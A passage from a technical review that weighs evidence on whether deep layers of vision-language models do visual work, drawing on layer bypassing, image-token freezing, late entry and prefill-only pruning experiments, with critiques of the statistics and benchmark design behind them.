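Results from text-only models make the alternative explanation plausible. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers from Qwen 2.5 7B, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 89.4 to 2.1 per cent. Full fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems raised the score only to 65.2 per cent. In a Llama model with the same share of layers removed, fine-tuning restored about 90 per cent of the original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4 per cent on tasks that require a written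 solution. This pattern resembles the one in Qwen3-VL, although no images were involved. Pruning also impaired performance on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, where the answer is a single token, so the length of the solutions does not fully explain the losses.

Giving the pruned model the same problems as text would help to separate the two abilities. For NuminaMath this is easy, because the problems began as text. Khaki, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VisTIRA*, had already made this comparison with intact models. On 5,000 NuminaMath problems, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.19 with text and 58.77 with images. Unpruned Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B also did better with text. The same comparison before and after pruning would give

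extra loss with images = (loss with images) − (loss with text)

The 2B model in the first table lost 12.65 points with images. Khaki, Safaei and Ginotra report results only with images, so the text scores in this example are invented. If the control scored 60 on the text versions and the pruned model scored 48, the text loss would be 12 points, and only 0.65 points of the image loss would be specific to images. If the pruned model scored 59 instead, the text loss would be 1 point, and 11.65 points would be specific to images.

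Even this extra loss would not measure reading alone. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, gave seven models the same problems as text and as images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.56 per cent on GSM8K with text and 30.71 with images. When it transcribed the image and then solved its own transcript as text, it scored 94.77, so it could evidently read the problems. Sun, Yuan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to shorter working, since models wrote answers 5 to 19 times shorter when the problem came as an image. If pruning made a model work in steps even less often, it would show an extra loss with images even if it read as well as before.

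Splitting the work between two models would separate losses in reading from losses in solving. If the pruned model transcribed each problem and the intact model solved it, any drop in accuracy would come from reading. Swapping the roles would isolate the loss in solving. This method suits NuminaMath better than Snapask, where a transcript would often leave out a diagram.

It could also miss a third kind of damage. *TIGER*, which likewise compares text problems with pictures of them, attributes the gap between the two to models that perceive the content correctly but fail to pass it on to the processes they use for reasoning over text. A layer that passed the content on would have a visual role. If that layer were removed, a model might still transcribe the problem correctly and solve it from text, and fail only when it had to solve it directly from the image.

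## Bypassing one layer at a time: when removal improves a task

Removing part of a layer can also raise a score. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, switched off the attention in one decoder layer at a time and found that vision-language models often improved at some task. They call a layer with this effect a task-interfering layer. If the gain is real, the layer was affecting the model's answers, even though it may look more redundant than a layer whose removal leaves the score unchanged.

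### Switching off attention in one layer

The study covers LLaVA-Next-LLaMA3-8B, which has 32 decoder layers, Qwen2-VL-2B, and two sizes of InternVL2. Liu, Wei and colleagues set the self-attention weights of a single layer to zero and left the rest of the model unchanged. Leaving out the normalisation steps, an intact layer computes

y = x + attention(x), then output = y + feed-forward(y)

With attention zeroed, y equals x and the output is x + feed-forward(x).

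They then measured accuracy on nearly 100 tasks from six benchmarks. For each task, the changes in accuracy form what they call the Task-Layer Interaction Vector:

v = (v₁, v₂, …, v_L), where vᵢ = accuracy with layer i bypassed − accuracy of the intact model

If a four-layer model scores 40 per cent intact and 34, 42, 39 and 40 per cent with each layer bypassed in turn, its vector of score changes, in percentage points, is (−6, +2, −1, 0). Liu, Wei and colleagues take a positive entry as a sign that the layer interferes with the task and a negative one as a sign that it helps.

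They also correlated the vectors of different tasks and grouped tasks with similar vectors into seven clusters. One cluster contains arithmetic, geometry and word problems, which they take as evidence that tasks requiring similar abilities depend on similar layers. However, most tasks in that cluster appear to be MathVista categories, and one question can belong to several of them. A geometry problem may count towards geometry reasoning, algebraic reasoning and geometry problem solving, and this overlap alone would make the vectors similar. The vectors for the same task also differ considerably between models, so a layer that interferes with a task in one model may not interfere with it in another.

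### Why a gain implies activity

If zeroing a layer's attention produces a genuine rise in accuracy on a task, that attention was changing answers in the intact model, and more of those changes were harmful than helpful on that task. Zeroing attention that had no effect on any answer would leave accuracy unchanged.

A method that ranks layers by the accuracy lost without them would delete this layer first. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) do this with text-only models, repeatedly deleting the layer whose removal gives the highest accuracy on 500 to 1,500 validation examples. Deleting one layer raised Llama 3.1 8B from 39 to 59 per cent on a difficult selection of school mathematics problems. The deletion is useful for that task, but it does not show that the layer had been doing nothing.

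However, a layer's activity does not have to be visual. For example, a layer might push the model towards option A regardless of the image, and removing that layer would raise the score on a test where A is rarely right.

### Choosing the layer on separate questions

Liu, Wei and colleagues zeroed one layer at a time in LLaVA-Next and Qwen2-VL and tested the models on MMMU, a benchmark of exam questions from 30 subjects. Zeroing a single layer produced a gain of more than 5 per cent on 54.1 per cent of tasks for LLaVA-Next and 75.6 per cent for Qwen2-VL. These figures apparently count a task if any layer produced such a gain, and with so many layers, some will do so by chance.

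MMMU's validation set has 30 questions per subject. Suppose that bypassing any layer changes the correctness of two of them, with gains and losses equally likely. A quarter of the time, both changes are gains and accuracy rises by 6.7 points. If the layers' effects were independent, the probability that at least one of 32 layers produces this gain when bypassed would be 1 − 0.75³², or 99.99 per cent. Real layers are not independent and some tasks may have more questions, but shares of 54 and 76 per cent are weak evidence of interference by themselves.

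Liu, Wei and colleagues provide better evidence with a method called TaLo, short for Task-Adaptive Layer Knockout, which chooses the layer on separate data:

1. Draw 10, 15 or 20 labelled questions from a pool kept apart from the test questions.
2. Zero the attention of each layer in turn and record the change in accuracy on these questions.
3. Choose the layer with the largest gain. If there is no clear winner, add more questions, up to twice, and then take the deepest of the remaining candidates.
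4. Bypass that layer for all the test questions.

The table counts the tasks whose test accuracy rose or fell, using the results on the project page for *Do All Individual Layers Help?*

| Model | Questions used to choose | Tasks up | Tasks down | Unchanged | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next, 8B | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | +3.91 |
| LLaVA-Next, 8B | 15 | 10 | 0 | 0 | +5.36 |
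| LLaVA-Next, 8B | 20 | 7 | 2 | 1 | +2.74 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 | +1.67 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0 | +1.39 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B | 20 | 2 | 5 | 3 | −0.34 |
| InternVL2, 26B | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 | +3.16 |
| InternVL2, 26B | 15 | 4 | 1 | 3 | +2.43 |

The results for LLaVA-Next are fairly consistent, and choosing the best of many layers can't explain them, because that choice didn't use the test questions. The test questions may have influenced the choice of tasks, however. Liu, Wei and colleagues concentrated on tasks where the intact model did poorly, and considered TaLo inapplicable to tasks where accuracy fell whichever layer was bypassed. If they judged this partly on the test questions, the averages are too favourable. A test on all six categories of MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image, avoids this problem. Scores rose in four categories and fell in two, with an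 average gain of 0.32 points.

Another of their checks is weaker than it looks. To check that their results were not an artefact of zeroing, they set all the attention weights to one uniform value instead, and found that accuracy under the two interventions was strongly correlated across tasks and layers. But a model will score higher on easy tasks than on hard ones under either intervention, so accuracies can correlate even if the changes in accuracy do not. When they applied TaLo to MMStar with each intervention, the two interventions changed accuracy in opposite directions in four of the six categories.

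There is also evidence that chance does not fully explain these improvements. The supplement to *Do All Individual Layers Help?* reports that repeating the selection on 50 resampled sets of questions tended to pick the same few layers for a given task, but different layers for mathematics and for reasoning about objects.

### Small tests and changed answer formats

The largest gain in the main results is 16.6 points, for Qwen2-VL on questions about maps in ScienceQA, when 15 questions were used to choose the layer to bypass. Scores on this task move in steps of 1/42, so the test presumably has 42 questions and the model got seven more of them right. When 10 questions were used to choose the layer, the model got one more right, and when 20 were used, there was no gain. The intact model's score also varied by five questions across these settings, from about 28.6 per cent in two of them to 16.7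 per cent in the third. Without the maps task, Qwen2-VL's average change in the 15-question setting would be −0.3 points instead of +1.39.

Choosing tasks with low scores also makes improvements harder to interpret. LLaVA-Next scored between 14 and 17 per cent on maps when intact, and between 17 and 26 per cent after the bypass. If these questions have four options, guessing would score 25 per cent, so a bypass that merely made the answers more random would raise the score.

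A bypass can also change how a model answers. In a geometry problem shown in the supplement, the intact model chooses 10 in a one-line reply. With a layer bypassed, the model chooses 9 and writes out its working. The problem calls for similar triangles, but the model applies the Pythagorean theorem, gets 8.944 and rounds it to the nearest option. A model can earn credit for such an answer without reading the diagram any better.

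Scoring programs add to this problem because they must extract the chosen answer from the model's text. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting answers from one text model's output on GSM8K, and the measured accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent. If a bypass makes a model state its choice more plainly, the score may rise even if the choice stays the same. Researchers could check for this by counting the answers the program fails to extract before and after the bypass, or by comparing the probabilities of the options.

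### When gains and losses cancel

A zero in the interaction vector is also hard to interpret. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after a bypass, with these results:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 70 per cent both times, so the entry in the vector is zero. But bypassing the layer changed whether 120 answers, or 12 per cent, were correct, and the gains and losses cancelled out.

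Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call such changes flips and observed them in compressed language models whose accuracy had barely changed. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original text models. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but got different questions right in 128 of those 145. The median share of flips was about five times the median change in accuracy. Most work on compression concerns changes to numerical precision, so these figures do not predict how many answers a layer bypass would flip, but gained and lost correct answers cancel out in the same way.

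Some flips occur without any intervention. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran a text model with the same settings, and 1.3 per cent of its scores changed because of small numerical errors. Changing the hardware or software raised the figure to as much as 2.8 per cent. In a test of 1,000 questions, that would be 13 to 28 flips. The 120 flips in the example are well above this level, but a proper experiment would run its own model twice to measure the level for that model.

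To test whether a net change could be due to chance, Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's 1947 test. Let b be the number of questions that go from right to wrong and c the number that go from wrong to right. Only these flips provide evidence about which version of the model is better. If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so b follows a binomial distribution with b + c trials and probability ½. A result is significant if a split at least this uneven would rarely occur by chance.

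Bypassing a layer chosen using 10 questions raised LLaVA-Next's accuracy on instance reasoning, an MMStar category about the objects in a picture, from 54.2 to 58.3 per cent, a net gain of 10 correct answers out of 240. This could mean that 10 answers changed from wrong to right and none changed the other way, or that there were, for example, 25 gains and 15 losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of 10 gains in 10 changes would be 1 in 1,024, while the chance of at least 25 gains in 40 changes would be about 8 per cent. Liu, Wei and colleagues do not report the individual changes needed to distinguish these cases.

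McNemar's test checks for a net change, so it would find no difference in the example with 60 gains and 60 losses. Kübler and colleagues criticise the use of flips alone to judge whether a compressed model has got worse, since harmless changes also produce flips. Their objection is fair when the purpose is to check quality, but a researcher who wants to know whether a layer was active also needs to count the flips and compare that count with the count from a rerun.

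### Changes that flip no answer

An answer can also lose support without becoming wrong. The change in the right answer's log-probability captures this:

Δ = log p(right answer, layer bypassed) − log p(right answer, intact model)

Suppose a bypass lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.90 to 0.60 on one question and raises it from 0.30 to 0.45 on another, where a wrong answer remains the most probable. Accuracy stays the same and no answers flip. With natural logarithms, Δ is −0.41 on the first question and +0.41 on the second. These changes average to zero, so changes in log-probability can cancel too. Their average size, ignoring sign, is 0.41. Reporting both averages would show whether the bypass hurt the model overall and how much it changed the probabilities of the right answers.

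Log-probabilities are also sensitive to format. If a bypass makes the model begin its answer with "The correct option is" instead of a letter, the probability of the right letter as the first word falls even though the model still ranks that option highest. Comparing the right option with the highest-scoring wrong one avoids much of this problem and gives a margin like the one in the green banana example. For graded scores like these, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test on the paired values.

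### Interference that may not be visual

Even a gain that survived all these checks would concern only the layer's attention. The feed-forward network still processes the image tokens and the words, so a layer whose attention makes no difference to a task may still do visual work. Liu, Wei and colleagues also zeroed feed-forward networks, and doing so in an early layer or the last one sharply reduced accuracy, by up to 47.6 points on coarse perception. Zeroing a single middle layer's network usually did little harm but brought no significant gains. The model can therefore do without most of the middle networks individually on these tests, which gives some support to the redundancy reading.

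Attention also connects the words of the question with each other and with the answer options, so zeroing a whole attention module removes these connections as well as those to the image. Naim and colleagues obtained large gains in models that receive no images, so interference can arise in language processing alone.

MMMU is a poor benchmark for telling these possibilities apart. One of its questions, discussed in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026), asks which pathway produces oxaloacetate and includes the Krebs cycle among the options, so anyone who knows some biochemistry can answer without the picture. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 51.2 per cent on MMMU, and *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that GPT-4o answers 52.3 per cent of the multiple-choice questions without the image. A better MMMU score after a bypass may therefore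 reflect better recall of facts.

A second run without the images, like the one in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, would help here too. If bypassing a layer raises the log-probability of the right answer by 0.30 with the image and by 0.28 without it, nearly all of the gain comes from the text. If the gain without the image is only 0.02, the layer was probably affecting how the model used the image. Liu, Wei and colleagues report no runs without images. Their gain on MMStar's instance reasoning questions is more likely to be a visual effect than their gains on MMMU, because a text-only Qwen2-7B scores 24.2 per cent on MMStar as a whole, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. But the bypass could have improved only the last step on those questions, in which the model matches information from the image to one of the options.

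## Skipping layers for image tokens only: ShortV, DeepInsert and later tests

Switching off a layer's attention affects every token, so a change in the score may come from the image or from the words alone. Skipping layers only for the image tokens helps separate these causes, because the question and answer still go through the whole model. In one experiment, image tokens skipped 24 of the 40 layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the model kept 99.2 per cent of its average score. This is some of the best evidence for redundancy in this literature, but it covers only one of the things a layer can do with an image.

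### Updating, reading and later processing

A layer updates the image tokens when it changes their vectors, for instance by combining neighbouring patches into an object. It transfers image information to the text positions when they attend to the image tokens. It does later processing when it works on image information already in the text positions, for instance by turning a colour into the word for it. In most of these models, the image comes before the question and each position attends only to earlier ones, so updates to the image tokens can't depend on the question.

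| Intervention | Updating | Reading | Later processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the whole layer | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Freezing the image tokens | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| Freezing only their attention or feed-forward part | Partly removed | Kept | Kept |
| Late entry of the image tokens | Removed in early layers | Removed in early layers | Kept |
| Early exit of the image tokens | Removed in late layers | Removed in late layers | Kept |
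| Attention knockout from image to text | Kept | Removed | Kept |

### ShortV: image tokens that stop changing

*ShortV* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stops some layers from updating the image tokens. In these layers, the image tokens take in no information from other positions and skip the feed-forward network, so they leave unchanged. The layer still computes keys and values for them, so the text tokens, which go through the whole layer, can still attend to them. The experiment therefore shows only whether a model needs a layer to update the image tokens.

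To choose the layers, Yuan and colleagues freeze the image tokens in one layer at a time and compare the model's output with that of the intact model. The layer contribution score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities for the next word:

LC(l) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)], summed over all words w

where p comes from the intact model and q from the model with image tokens frozen in layer l. Suppose the intact model gives "green" a probability of 0.90 and "yellow" 0.10. If freezing changes these to 0.88 and 0.12, the score is about 0.002. If it changes them to 0.60 and 0.40, the score is about 0.23. The answer is "green" each time, so accuracy would register neither change. But the score covers only the next word after the prompt, so it reveals little about the rest of a caption.

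ShortV averaged the score over 20 questions from GQA and 20 captions from Flickr30K, then froze the image tokens in the lowest-scoring layers. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-13B without retraining.

| Benchmark | Intact | 24 layers frozen | 32 layers frozen | 36 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA (questions about scenes) | 63.3 | 62.0 | 59.3 | 58.7 |
| MMBench (broad multiple choice) | 68.9 | 68.6 | 64.5 | 62.9 |
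| SEED-Bench (broad multiple choice) | 68.2 | 68.0 | 63.2 | 62.5 |
| MMMU (exam questions) | 35.4 | 35.8 | 33.6 | 33.2 |
| MMStar (questions that need the image) | 36.1 | 37.1 | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| Flickr30K (captions, CIDEr) | 79.6 | 76.4 | 68.4 | 62.8 |

With 36 layers frozen, the image tokens change in only four layers, yet the model keeps 93 per cent of its GQA score, but only 79 per cent of its captioning score. MMMU and MMStar add little evidence, because the intact model doesn't score far above chance on them. Some GQA questions can be answered without the image, and Yuan and colleagues don't report a score without images, so the model probably keeps less than 93 per cent of what the image contributes to its GQA score.

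The 24 frozen layers are 0, 1, 2, 17 and the whole second half (20 to 39), so the image tokens don't change after layer 19. No experiment was needed to select the last layer. Its updates to the image tokens can't affect the answer because no later layer uses them, so its score is always exactly zero. The text tokens can still attend to the image tokens in that layer, and a low score for updating the image tokens isn't evidence against this.

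Comparing ShortV with VTW (visual token withdrawal) shows how much the distinction between updating image tokens and reading them matters. VTW discards all image tokens after a chosen layer, so later layers can neither update nor read them. In the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B, Yuan and colleagues compared VTW from layer 16 with ShortV, which froze image tokens in layers 17 to 31 and four earlier layers.

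| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VQAv2 | GQA | MMBench | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 76.5 | 61.9 | 64.1 | 66.1 |
| Image tokens frozen in 19 layers | 75.7 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 66.2 |
| Image tokens discarded after layer 16 | 66.3 | 55.1 | 64.0 | 66.2 |

Both methods stop updating the image tokens in almost the whole second half of the model. On VQAv2, the model loses 0.8 points when text tokens can still attend to the image tokens there and 10.2 points when they can't. Most of the visual processing that this test detects in the second half is therefore text tokens attending to image tokens. The two multiple-choice tests don't detect the loss of either this attention or the updates. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 20 frozen layers and found a larger contrast on OCRBench, which tests the reading of printed and handwritten text. The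 intact model scored 31.5, the model with frozen image tokens 28.1, and the model with no image tokens in the late layers 5.2.

When Yuan and colleagues instead froze the text tokens in the 19 layers that scored lowest for text, the GQA score fell to 2.9. They conclude that layers are less effective for image tokens than for text tokens, but the two tests are not equivalent. Freezing text tokens stops them from taking in information from other tokens and processing it further in those layers, and it also freezes the position that produces the answer. The low score most likely means that the model stopped giving usable answers.

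Freezing image tokens in 19 randomly chosen layers lowered GQA to 56.1 and MMBench to 58.4, about 91 per cent of the intact scores. Ma and colleagues found that deleting whole layers at random does much more damage to vision-language models. This difference suggests that much of the damage from deletion comes from losing the layers' other functions. Choosing the layers by cosine similarity gave a GQA score of 59.5, between the random choice and ShortV's 60.9. Cosine similarity underestimated the importance of early layers and overestimated that of deep layers, probably because a small early change can affect every later layer.

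### Letting the image in late

Late entry, in which the image tokens skip the first layers, also prevents text tokens from attending to them in those layers. In *DeepInsert*, Choraria, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this on LLaVA-1.5-7B with its existing weights, then trained new versions with late entry from the start.

| Image tokens enter at | POPE, without retraining | POPE, after retraining |
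|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (intact) | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Layer 4 | 84.4 | 86.0 |
| Layer 8 | 77.9 | 84.8 |
| Layer 12 | 56.3 | 83.9 |
| Layer 16 | 47.8 | Not reported |

If the POPE scores are accuracies, guessing gives 50, so the original model scores 36.0 points above chance. That margin falls to 34.4 when image tokens enter at layer 4, 27.9 at layer 8 and 6.3 at layer 12. Without retraining, the model therefore does nearly as well on this test when the first four layers neither update nor read image tokens, but not when the first twelve layers skip them. Retraining raises the layer 12 score to 83.9, which again shows what a differently trained model can learn. The retrained model still scored only 55.2 on MMBench, against 66.1 for the baseline.

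POPE scores barely changed when Madinei and colleagues removed a quarter of Qwen3-VL's layers, so their fall here is notable. The test may miss subtle damage, but scores do drop when a model can hardly use the image.

POPE requires only one-word answers. In tasks with longer answers, Choraria and colleagues noticed that, without retraining, the models generated shorter text the later the image or sound entered. In LTU, an audio model they also tested, the text became so short that the caption evaluation seemed to fail. A change in length can also raise a model's score. Hartman and colleagues report that late entry without retraining raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score, CIDEr, from 0.819 to 0.902. If its captions became shorter, they may just have been closer in length to the human captions, so the higher score need not mean that the model recognized more in the image.

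*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* measures the effect of skipping more strictly. It averages scores on six benchmarks and rescales the result so that 1 is the intact model and 0 is the same model with no image in any layer. A score of 0.9 means the model keeps 90 per cent of what the image adds. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B, skipping the first six layers for the image tokens kept the score above 0.9. Skipping about half the network reduced performance to a random level.

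In the same paper, layers were also skipped for text-only prompts, and performance on language tasks collapsed after a few early layers were skipped. The paper suggests that these layers assemble words and phrases from pieces of words, which image tokens hardly need. This gives the redundancy reading a plausible mechanism at early depths, because a layer can be essential to the model and still do little for the image.

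### What attention knockout adds

In that study, skipped layers neither update the image tokens nor let text tokens attend to them, while attention knockout blocks only the attention. If skipping a range of layers hurts performance and knockout in the same range does not, the loss must come from the image tokens not being updated.

In OneVision-4B, blocking text tokens from attending to image tokens up to about layer 12 left performance unchanged, but skipping layers 6 to 12 for image tokens, as well as the earlier layers, greatly reduced it. Layers 6 to 12 therefore change the image tokens in a way that later layers need, although the text takes nothing essential from them yet. Looking only at text-to-image attention would wrongly suggest that these layers do no visual work. In LLaVA, performance falls at the same depths under both interventions, so this comparison can't separate updating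 the image tokens from reading them.

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* also tests skipping a window of five layers at different depths in each model. The most damaging window was around layer 8 in LLaVA, 12 in InternVL2 and 16 in OneVision. Skipping windows at the start or the end had no effect on performance. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this fits the other experiments well. ShortV keeps updating image tokens at layer 1 and in most layers from 4 to 16, and DeepInsert's scores without training fall most steeply when the image misses layers 8 to 11.

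When skipping the first five layers for image tokens does not hurt performance, those layers may do nothing useful to the tokens, or the next few layers may do the same work instead. Recording how later layers update the image tokens after a skip would help distinguish these explanations, but these studies report only the effect on performance.

### Attention and feed-forward networks, skipped separately

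Image tokens can change a great deal in a layer without affecting the answer. Luo and colleagues estimated how far each layer's change to the image tokens moves the state at the last position of the prompt, where the answer begins:

influence(l) = ‖J(l) ΔV(l)‖

Here ΔV(l) is the layer's change to the image tokens, and J(l) describes how the final state responds to small changes in them. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens changed much more after layer 24, while the estimated influence of those changes kept falling. The paper calls such updates "answer-silent". Part of the fall is unavoidable, because later layers have fewer layers after them that could use their updates. The estimate also does not extend past the first answer token.

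They then froze the image tokens after layer 24 and let the text tokens keep attending to them. LLaVA-1.5-7B went from 61.9 to 61.1 on GQA and from 58.2 to 57.2 on TextVQA. Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, went from 61.6 to 61.3 on GQA and from 80.0 to 80.1 on TextVQA. Because TextVQA requires the model to read text in photographs, the Qwen3-VL result is good evidence that updating image tokens in the last third of its layers does little to help it produce the first words of short answers.

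Luo and colleagues then studied the two parts of an image-token update, attention and the feed-forward network, separately. In each layer, they skipped one part, the other, or both for the image tokens, and measured the change in the model's output with the same divergence as ShortV, using 42 examples from six benchmarks. Their method ranks the layers by the sum of the divergences from skipping each part alone, then simplifies the lowest-ranked layers. In each of these, it keeps the part whose removal changes the output more, or freezes the image tokens entirely if removing both parts changes the output little.

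The table shows the results of simplifying 28 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 36 layers for image tokens under a fixed rule. Text tokens still went through every layer in full.

| Skipped for image tokens in 28 layers | GQA | POPE | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.6 | 89.1 | 82.8 |
| Feed-forward networks | 59.6 | 89.3 | 61.7 |
| Attention | 53.6 | 78.6 | 11.2 |
| Both | 26.8 | 57.1 | 20.0 |

On GQA, skipping the feed-forward networks lowers the score by 2.0 points and skipping attention lowers it by 8.0, but skipping both lowers it by 34.8. If the rules apply to the same layers, as seems likely, each part can compensate for much of the other's absence. This resembles the green banana example, in which the model could do without either layer but not both. Skipping only the feed-forward networks gives almost no sign on GQA and POPE that they do visual work, but it lowers the OCRBench score by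 21.1 points. On OCRBench, unlike on GQA, skipping both parts gives a slightly higher score than skipping attention alone. Feed-forward networks may do harm when they receive image tokens that have not exchanged information, though nobody tested this.

The result also qualifies *Look Less, Reason More*, which describes attention among image tokens as redundant in deep layers and the feed-forward networks as essential. That may hold for a limited set of deep layers. But 28 of the 36 layers were affected here, so many of them must be earlier layers, where attention appears to matter more than the feed-forward networks.

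Choosing separately for each layer which part to keep gave 60.0 on GQA and 89.2 on POPE. For OCRBench, the paper reports 76.4 in one table and 71.2 in another for what appears to be the same setting. Both figures are well above 61.7, so the choice matters, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

### Conditions under which skipping should be safe

Hartman and colleagues propose conditions that can be checked beforehand, without labelled answers. Late entry should be safe if the image tokens barely change in the layers they miss and the text tokens attend little to them there. For early exit, it should be enough that the text tokens attend little to the image tokens in the remaining layers.

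They measure change by the average cosine distance between a token's vectors in adjacent layers, and by the share of tokens for which this distance is below 0.05. They measure reading by the visual attention ratio, which is the attention weight that the answer token gives to all image tokens, summed over the attention heads. The paper's practical algorithm doesn't quite follow the argument, because for late entry it checks only the distances, not the attention.

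The conditions are a reasonable first check, and they predict that inserting image tokens at layer 8 or 12 will hurt LLaVA-1.5. But the results on questions about text and documents show that late insertion can hurt even when the distances are small.

| Model | Average distance at layer 4 | Tokens below 0.05 | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, entry at layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.020 | 99.2% | 57.9% | 56.4% |
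| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.019 | 99.5% | 69.2% | 67.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.007 | 96.7% | 70.3% | 54.0% |

The image tokens of LLaVA-NeXT change about a third as much as those of LLaVA-1.5-7B, yet LLaVA-NeXT loses more than ten times as many points when they enter at a later layer. Similarly, more than 92 per cent of Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens are below the threshold at layer 4, yet its accuracy on general questions falls from 82.3 to 58.7 per cent.

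Several things could cause this. Text tokens may already take information from the image tokens in those layers. Small changes also add up. A cosine distance of 0.007 is an angle of about 7 degrees, so four such steps in the same direction give an angle of about 27 degrees and a distance of 0.11. A later layer may also depend on a small change made in an earlier one.

Attention weight is also an unreliable measure of how much information text tokens take from the image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers, so having image tokens exit at layer 28 removes little or nothing and can serve as a baseline for exit at layer 20. On general questions, the visual attention ratio at layer 20 was 8.43, and the earlier exit lowered accuracy from 87.4 to 85.3 per cent. On multimodal reasoning, the ratio was only 1.49, but accuracy fell more, from 59.3 to 53.3 per cent. A little attention may carry the one detail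 that a problem needs, and a ratio measured at the answer token can miss what other text tokens take from the image.

### The best case for little visual work

The redundancy reading is strongest in its claim that late layers do little useful updating of image tokens. This is certain for the last layer and well supported for the second half of LLaVA-1.5. Yuan and colleagues found much the same in LLaVA-NeXT, where the 7B model kept 99.0 per cent of its average score with 19 layers frozen and the 13B model kept 99.5 per cent with 24. The late freezing of Qwen3-VL-8B extends the claim to a newer model.

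This evidence also avoids most of the problems with whole-layer deletion. There was no retraining, so no part of the model could have learned to replace the lost updates. The layers scored low on a measure that detects changes in probability as well as in the answer. Freezing many of them together did little harm, which would be surprising if they had merely been compensating for one another. Nobody tested whether the text layers responded differently to the frozen tokens, so some compensation within a single pass remains possible.

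Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, offer a reason why late updating might matter so little. They studied LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One of their measures is the effective rank of the image tokens, the number of directions over which their vectors are in effect spread:

effective rank = exp(−Σ λ(i) log λ(i))

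where the λ(i) are the shares of the total along each direction. Ten equal shares give a rank of 10. After a short adjustment in the early layers, the effective rank of the image tokens levelled off, as did two other measures of their geometry, while the text tokens kept reorganising. This alone doesn't show that updating stops. Rotating all the image vectors together would leave the effective rank unchanged, and the late image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 do change a great deal.

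Ghosh and colleagues ran a more direct test, which supports the claim better. At a given layer, they replaced the image tokens with those that the same image had produced at an earlier layer, and let the model continue. The captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept almost the same meaning, with a similarity close to 1.0 even when the two layers were far apart. When they did the same with text tokens, similarity fell steadily as the distance between layers grew. Similarity of meaning is a lenient measure, since a caption can omit a detail or give a wrong number and still score highly.

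The evidence for early layers is decent but narrower. In three models, over 90 per cent of the image's contribution remained when image tokens skipped the first six layers and were neither updated nor read there. Fine-tuning results in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* give indirect support. Training only the projector and layers 6 to 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 98.9 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning, while training all the other layers instead reached 93.7 per cent. The outer layers evidently gain less from visual training, although they may still use abilities they already had.

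These results may not hold for every model. When Luo and colleagues applied ShortV to 20 layers, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 96.5 per cent of its average score and Qwen3-VL-8B kept 97.1 per cent, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only 75.7 per cent. Its POPE score fell from 87.6 to 58.9 and its OCRBench score from 84.1 to 45.5. Twenty layers are 71 per cent of that model but 56 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B, which may explain part of the difference. The result need not contradict the finding that image tokens are interchangeable in the same model, because in that test the text tokens had attended to normally updated image tokens in every layer before the replacement. Under ShortV, the image tokens they attend to can be frozen throughout.

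Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether models need to read image tokens in later layers, by removing the tokens altogether after a chosen layer. Performance on multiple-choice questions with single-token answers held up under fairly early removal. Captions approached their original quality only when the image tokens stayed until late in the model, and InternVL recovered least. So the models still need to read image tokens late on to write a good caption, even though it makes almost no difference which layer's image tokens they read there. Early removal also hurt performance on questions that required both the option and its exact wording, partly because strict scoring counts a harmless change of wording as an error.

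Ghosh and colleagues report a similar split in written reasoning. Removing image tokens earlier changed the intermediate steps more than the final answers. A benchmark that checks only final answers would therefore miss part of what the image contributes in the deeper layers.

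## Removing deep layers only while the prompt is read: generation and hallucination

A layer could matter when a model generates captions or step-by-step reasoning but hardly at all during prefill, when the model reads the prompt. Prefill-Only Pruning, the method in *POP* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026), skips the last third of the decoder layers during prefill and uses every layer while generating the answer. Without retraining, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 80.73 on TextVQA with this method, compared with 82.24 for the intact model.

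### Virtual gates

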